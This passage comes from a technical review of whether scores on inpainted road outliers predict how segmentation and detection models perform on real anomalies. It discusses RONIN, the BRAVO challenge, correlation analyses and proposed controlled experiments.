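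Knowing the outlier classes in advance was not decisive either. De Jorge and colleagues also fine-tuned the detectors on inpainted versions of the 25 outlier classes in the test sets. On the edited Cityscapes scenes, RPL then reached an F1 of 86.1%, slightly less than the 87.6% it reached with inpainted COCO classes. They think this may be because the COCO classes are more varied.

A cleaner experiment would use two unrelated inpainting models, A and B, to paint the same objects in the same places. One detector would be trained on A's images and another on B's, and both would be tested on both sets. If each did better on images from the model it was trained on, the average difference would measure how much a detector gains when its training and test images come from the same model.

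### Detectors that use inpainting themselves

Some outlier detectors contain a diffusion model, which ties them more closely to an inpainted test set than shared training images do. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents RONIN, which checks the boxes of an existing detector. Suppose the detector draws a box around a sheep and labels it "pedestrian". RONIN masks the central 90% of the box's width and height and has Stable Diffusion 2 paint a pedestrian there. The original object should resemble the painted one only if the label is correct.

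RONIN combines three similarities into one score:

score = sim(object, label)² · sim(object, repainted object) / sim(repainted object, label)

RONIN's comparisons are cosine similarities. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same form, compares the pictures with the label, and the image model SimCLRv2 compares the two pictures with each other. A low score marks an outlier. With known classes from the driving dataset BDD100K and outliers from COCO, RONIN had an AUROC of 92.9% and accepted 26% of outliers at the threshold where it accepted 95% of in-distribution objects.

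If the sheep itself came from Stable Diffusion, it could share textures, lighting or missing fine detail with the repainted pedestrian. Suppose the similarities for a real sheep are 0.20 with the label, 0.40 with the repainted object, and 0.28 between the repainted object and the label. The score is

0.20² · 0.40 / 0.28 = 0.057

If a shared generator raises the similarity between the two pictures to 0.50, the score rises to 0.071. The inpainted sheep then looks more like an ID object than a real sheep would, so the test underestimates RONIN's performance.

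The bias could also go the other way. Inpainted animals may tend to be typical and clearly recognisable, especially after a filter has removed the ambiguous ones. An inpainted sheep could then match the label "pedestrian" less closely than a real sheep seen from behind at dusk would. If its similarity to the label fell from 0.20 to 0.17, the score would fall to 0.041 and the sheep would be easier to flag.

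No one appears to have measured either effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested RONIN with different inpainting models. With Pascal VOC as the known data and COCO as outliers, the AUROC ranged from 88.0% with the one-step model InstaFlow to 94.0% with Stable Diffusion 3. RONIN therefore does not depend on a particular generator, but they tested it only on real photographs, so the results do not show what happens when the same generator produces both the test object and the repainted object.

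Another of their experiments suggests that shared textures would have a limited effect. With all three similarities weighted equally, the AUROC in the same setting was 87.8%. It fell only slightly, to 86.1%, without the comparison between the two pictures, where shared textures would matter most, and much further, to 69.7%, without the comparison between the object and its label. A bias towards typical-looking objects would affect the comparison with the label, so this bias may be the greater risk. A tester could measure both effects by inpainting the same outliers with two different generators and running RONIN with each generator on each set.

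## Whether scores on synthetic outliers predict scores on real ones

Even if a detector responds to the inpainted sheep itself and not to traces of editing, it may detect inpainted sheep more or less easily than real ones. To learn whether scores on synthetic outliers predict scores on real ones, researchers have to test the same models on both.

### Forty segmenters on real and inpainted outliers

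Loiseau and colleagues ran this comparison with 40 publicly available segmenters trained only on Cityscapes, from the small MobileNetV3 to large transformers such as SegFormer-B5. These models label known classes and have no built-in anomaly score, so the group derived two from their outputs, entropy and MaxLogit. MaxLogit is the highest raw class score a pixel receives before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A low MaxLogit suggests that the pixel matches no known class well.

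The real outliers came from RoadAnomaly21, the 100 web photographs in SegmentMeIfYouCan, because its objects are similar in size to the inpainted ones. The group compared the results with those on all 23,040 automatically edited images and on 656 images that people had selected from them. They measured the agreement with the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's score on edited scenes, y is its score on real ones, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the 40 models. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

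| What was compared | Curated images (656) | All images (23,040) |
|---|---|---|
| entropy on the outliers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, FPR95, AUPR-in and AUPR-out | about 0.8 | somewhat lower |

The detection metrics were harder to predict than the entropy, probably because they also depend on the ordinary pixels. RoadAnomaly21 differs from Cityscapes in its backgrounds as well as its objects, and Loiseau and colleagues note that these backgrounds already confuse the weaker models. The edited scenes have Cityscapes backgrounds, so they cannot reproduce that confusion. The correlation might therefore be higher than 0.8 if the real outliers were on familiar streets, but RoadAnomaly21 cannot show this.

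With 40 independent models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.89. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related, including eight versions of SegFormer.

### Rankings and error rates

A high correlation across detectors helps a tester rank them, but not estimate their error rates on real roads. Suppose three detectors have false positive rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on edited scenes, and 40%, 50% and 60% on real ones. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is right, but every rate measured on the edited scenes is 30 percentage points too low.

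A detector's score also varies between real test sets, so there is no single real score to predict. In the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues, Mask2Anomaly, fine-tuned on pasted objects, had an AUPRC of 94.7% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, 78.9% on RoadAnomaly and 64.5% on Lost and Found. Some of this variation arises because outliers make up a different share of the pixels in each set.

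A tester who has real scores for some models can fit a line relating them to the synthetic scores, then use it to estimate another model's real score. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the standard deviation of the real scores. If that standard deviation is 5 AUROC points, the typical error is about 3 points.

The ranking is not fully reliable either. If the two scores jointly follow a bell curve, edited scenes put two randomly chosen models in the right order with a probability of

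1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = 0.8, synthetic scores put one pair of models in five in the wrong order. The models in this study also differ greatly in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For a group of models whose synthetic scores vary only half as much, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.55. Synthetic scores are therefore much less reliable for choosing between two good detectors than for telling a good one from a bad one.

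For tests in unfamiliar weather, Loiseau and colleagues suggest using generated images as the first step of validation, to discard weak models before testing the rest on real data. This would suit outlier tests too, since discarding weak models relies only on large differences between them. The correlation offers less support for conclusions about a particular object, because the study compared each model's overall scores and not its scores on each kind of object. For example, a model that finds inpainted zebras may still miss real ones.

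### Better images and better predictions

The curated images make up 2.8% of the full set, but scores on them predicted the detection metrics better than scores on the full set did. The curators chose images for realism and excluded any that had strong differences in colour saturation or showed only part of an object, such as an animal's head. They did not search exhaustively, so many good images remain among the rest.

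This is direct evidence that the quality of the edits affects how well a test predicts real scores. But the curators may have changed more than realism. The original prompts named 42 kinds of object, and the version of the 656 images in a later benchmark contains 26, so the selection apparently dropped 16. It may also have removed images with wrong outlines. Comparing the curated images with a random sample of the same 26 kinds would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of objects.

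Curation made no difference to the entropy correlation, perhaps because a model's overall entropy averages over so many pixels that some bad edits barely change it. FPR95 depends much more on the lowest-scoring outlier pixels, which will include many of the mislabelled pixels if an outline includes some road or the inpainting model painted a car.

Training was less sensitive than testing to the quality of the synthetic images, so images good enough for training may not be good enough for testing. Loiseau and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of RbA, a detector that treats a region as an outlier if it fits no known class, and tested them on RoadAnomaly21. The smaller version reached an AUPRC of 84.9% with the curated images and 84.8% with all of them, and the larger version reached 88.0% and 88.6%.

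A better image generator might improve predictions too. Loiseau and colleagues tested this for changes in weather and location, but not for outliers. They generated whole street scenes from the Cityscapes label maps, measured how accurately the 40 segmenters labelled the known classes, and compared this with their accuracy on real photographs. The table shows how well three kinds of test images predicted accuracy on the real photographs.

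| Real photographs | Unedited Cityscapes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

SDXL, the larger model, was clearly better for India and fog but made little difference for snow and night. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation, so more images from the same generator would probably not have closed the gap.

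In the first column, ordinary Cityscapes photographs predicted the ranking in fog as well as images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did, because models that are good in clear weather tend to be good in fog. The outlier study has no such baseline, so some of its correlation of 0.8 could arise because stronger segmenters do better on both kinds of test.

The outlier images in that study came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Repeating the comparison with FLUX.1 Fill or Qwen-Image-Edit, using the same 40 models and the same objects, would show whether scores on images from newer editors better predict scores on real outliers.

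### The BRAVO challenge

The 656 curated images became part of BRAVO, a public competition for segmenters that attracted nearly 100 submissions in 2024. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports that the competition combined these images with real outliers from SegmentMeIfYouCan, real scenes in bad weather or darkness, and Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops, light flares or replaced backgrounds. The rules barred participants from using generative models to augment their training data, which reduced the risk that a model would score well because it had learned to recognise inpainted regions.

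The organisers calculated a summary score for each part of the benchmark and correlated the scores across submissions.

| Part of the benchmark | Correlation with real outliers | Correlation with inpainted outliers |
|---|---|---|
| inpainted outliers | 0.69 | – |
| real outliers | – | 0.69 |
| night | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| light flares | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| artificial raindrops | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| snow | 0.03 | 0.59 |
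| replaced backgrounds | −0.02 | 0.55 |
| fog | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| rain | −0.04 | 0.57 |

Detectors' scores on the inpainted scenes predicted their scores on real outliers far better than scores on any other part of the benchmark did. However, scores on the inpainted scenes agreed slightly more with scores at night than with scores on real outliers.

The way BRAVO calculates its scores helps explain this. The summary for real outliers contains only outlier metrics, while the summary for inpainted scenes also covers how accurately a model labels the known classes and how well its confidence reflects its errors, as do the summaries for bad weather. Across all submissions, the combined scores for known classes and for outliers had almost no correlation (−0.05), so mixing them makes the inpainted scenes a poorer predictor of outlier detection than they might otherwise be. The low correlation also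 suggests that general accuracy is a poor substitute for an outlier test, at least among models built for this competition.

*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) gives an extreme example. It describes several fine-tuned versions of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a huge image collection. The version with a Mask2Former decoder had the best summary score of 18 methods on real outliers (94.4) but came sixth on inpainted scenes (64.3). Its score on inpainted scenes was low because its confidence on known classes was unreliable, not because it was bad at finding inpainted objects. Its AUPRC for outliers, averaged over the real and inpainted sets, was the highest of all at 84.1%. Since it could score at most 100% on the real set, it must have scored at least 68.2% on the inpainted one.

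The correlation also depends heavily on which methods are included. Across the 18 methods that Kerssies and colleagues list, the summary scores on real and inpainted outliers correlate at 0.65. Most of that agreement came from the team's six DINOv2 models, most of which did very well on both sets. Among the remaining 12 methods, the correlation is only 0.20, though 12 are too few for a precise estimate and the mixed summary may have lowered the value.

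The 2025 edition still uses the same 656 inpainted images with 26 objects, according to *BRAVO Challenge* (2025), a page by UNCV, the workshop on uncertainty in computer vision that hosts the competition. This edition also adds a track for models trained only on synthetic datasets. Publishing each submission's outlier metrics separately for the real and inpainted sets would show more directly than another edition of the combined score whether scores on inpainted outliers predict scores on real ones.

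### The same outliers in different street scenes

A detector's score can change greatly with the background, even when the kinds of outlier stay the same. The table gives the AUPRC of two detectors on the three inpainted test sets of de Jorge and colleagues, which share 25 outlier classes.

| Detector | Fine-tuned on | Cityscapes | Indian scenes | Bad weather or darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | nothing | 35.4% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
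| Mask2Anomaly | pasted objects | 93.9% | 85.5% | 72.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | inpainted objects | 94.7% | 89.1% | 72.0% |
| RPL | nothing | 13.8% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| RPL | pasted objects | 88.4% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| RPL | inpainted objects | 94.3% | 90.0% | 81.2% |

Scores generally fell as the scenes became less like Cityscapes. The exception is Mask2Anomaly without fine-tuning, which did better on the Indian scenes than on Cityscapes. The individual objects and their positions differed between the sets, so not every small change in the table is due to the background.

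Differences in the share of outlier pixels could also affect AUPRC, but would not directly affect the false positive rate at 95% outlier recall. For Mask2Anomaly fine-tuned on pasted objects, this rate rose from 0.5% on Cityscapes to 1.0% on the Indian scenes and 6.2% in bad weather or darkness. The increase fits the group's finding that unfamiliar conditions mainly raise the scores of ordinary pixels.

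The background can affect which detector scores higher. After fine-tuning on inpainted objects, Mask2Anomaly scored 94.7% on Cityscapes and RPL scored 94.3%, but RPL was ahead by 9.2 points in bad weather or darkness. Someone choosing a detector for a vehicle that drives at night would have no reason to prefer RPL if they tested only on Cityscapes scenes, although it would be the better choice.

Scores on an edited test set therefore best predict scores on real outliers when the roads resemble those in the set's photographs. If a vehicle will drive in rain or darkness, the tester should inpaint outliers into photographs taken in those conditions and report the results separately.

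### Different objects in the same scenes

Mütze and colleagues came close to the reverse experiment when they replaced the real obstacles in Lost and Found scenes with their WordNet mixtures. Grounding DINO's AUPRC was almost the same on real and synthetic objects, 0.652 and 0.659, and they concluded that the two were about equally challenging for it. But the match is partly an accident, because the synthetic objects were apparently easier to find and the poor fit of the old boxes masked the difference.

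Relative scores are more informative. The group tested four open-vocabulary detectors with five search prompts each, such as "object" and "obstacle on the street", and one conventional detector without a prompt. Across these 21 combinations, AUPRC on synthetic objects correlates with AUPRC on real ones at about 0.90. For all four open-vocabulary detectors, the prompt that worked best on synthetic objects also worked best on real ones.

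The ranking of the detectors was less consistent. With their best prompts, YOLO-World came second and OmDet third on real objects, but they swapped places on synthetic ones. The shared scenes probably also raised the correlation, because a prompt that triggers false alarms on a kerb or manhole cover does so in both versions of the scene.

### Misses in individual scenes

Mütze and colleagues tested whether Grounding DINO missed objects in the same scenes regardless of what the object was. They made four synthetic versions of the dataset with slightly different inpainting settings, edited each scene 20 times per version, and counted the missed objects. The counts correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between the synthetic versions, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the misses on real objects.

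Some of the gap is expected because each real scene contains only one object, so its number of misses is either 0 or 1. Suppose a detector misses 90% of objects in a tenth of the scenes and 5% in the others, whether the objects are real or synthetic. Two synthetic versions with 20 objects per scene would then have an expected correlation of 0.96. The correlation between a synthetic version and the real scenes would be only about 0.73, because one object is a poor measure of a scene's difficulty. The correlations of 0.44 to 0.61 should be compared with a ceiling like 0.73 rather than with 1.

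The old boxes may also explain some of the agreement between the synthetic versions. If the original obstacle was a long plank, its flat box would fit most inpainted objects badly in every version. The scene would then seem difficult even if Grounding DINO found each new object.

Mütze and colleagues suspected that the object's position was the main cause, which fits the blind spots they found with random objects and with robots. YOLO-World had trouble over most of the road, while Grounding DINO was more reliable outside its blind spots.

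From this, they conclude that position affects detection more than the kind of object does. The robot results show that position matters when the kind of object stays the same, but not that the kind matters less. Testing that would require painting several kinds of object, such as sheep, robots and tyres, at the same set of positions and comparing how much the miss rate varies with each factor. The objects would also need to be the same size, since small objects are harder to detect at any position.

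If position does have a large effect, scores on edited and real test sets can differ because their objects are in different places. A tester could reduce this problem by matching the positions and sizes of inpainted objects to those in the real set. For future work, Mütze and colleagues propose testing prediction more directly by putting real objects in the blind spots that synthetic ones reveal. If the detector misses the real objects there but finds them a few metres away, the edited scenes have predicted a specific failure.

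### Whether remains of the original object raise the agreement

Scores on edited and real scenes could also agree because the replacement object resembles the original obstacle. At a denoising strength below 1, the replacement may inherit the obstacle's colour, brightness or outline, so a detector that missed a dark, flat obstacle may also miss its dark, flat replacement. This would raise the correlation with the real scenes without making the test a better predictor for genuinely new objects.

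This is a conjecture, and the published correlations barely test it. Two of the synthetic versions, made at a strength of 0.7, had correlations of 0.506 and 0.454 with the real scenes, and a version made at a strength of 1 had a correlation of 0.438. This order fits the conjecture, but chance or other settings could easily account for it. The two versions made at 0.7 differ by 0.052, while the lower of them differs from the version made at 1 by only 0.016.

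A proper test would use the same scenes, prompts, masks and random seeds at several inpainting strengths, up to pure noise. People or a recogniser would remove edits that regenerated the original object, and every new object would get its own bounding box. If the correlation with scores on real scenes still fell steadily as the strength rose, remains of the old objects would be the likely cause.
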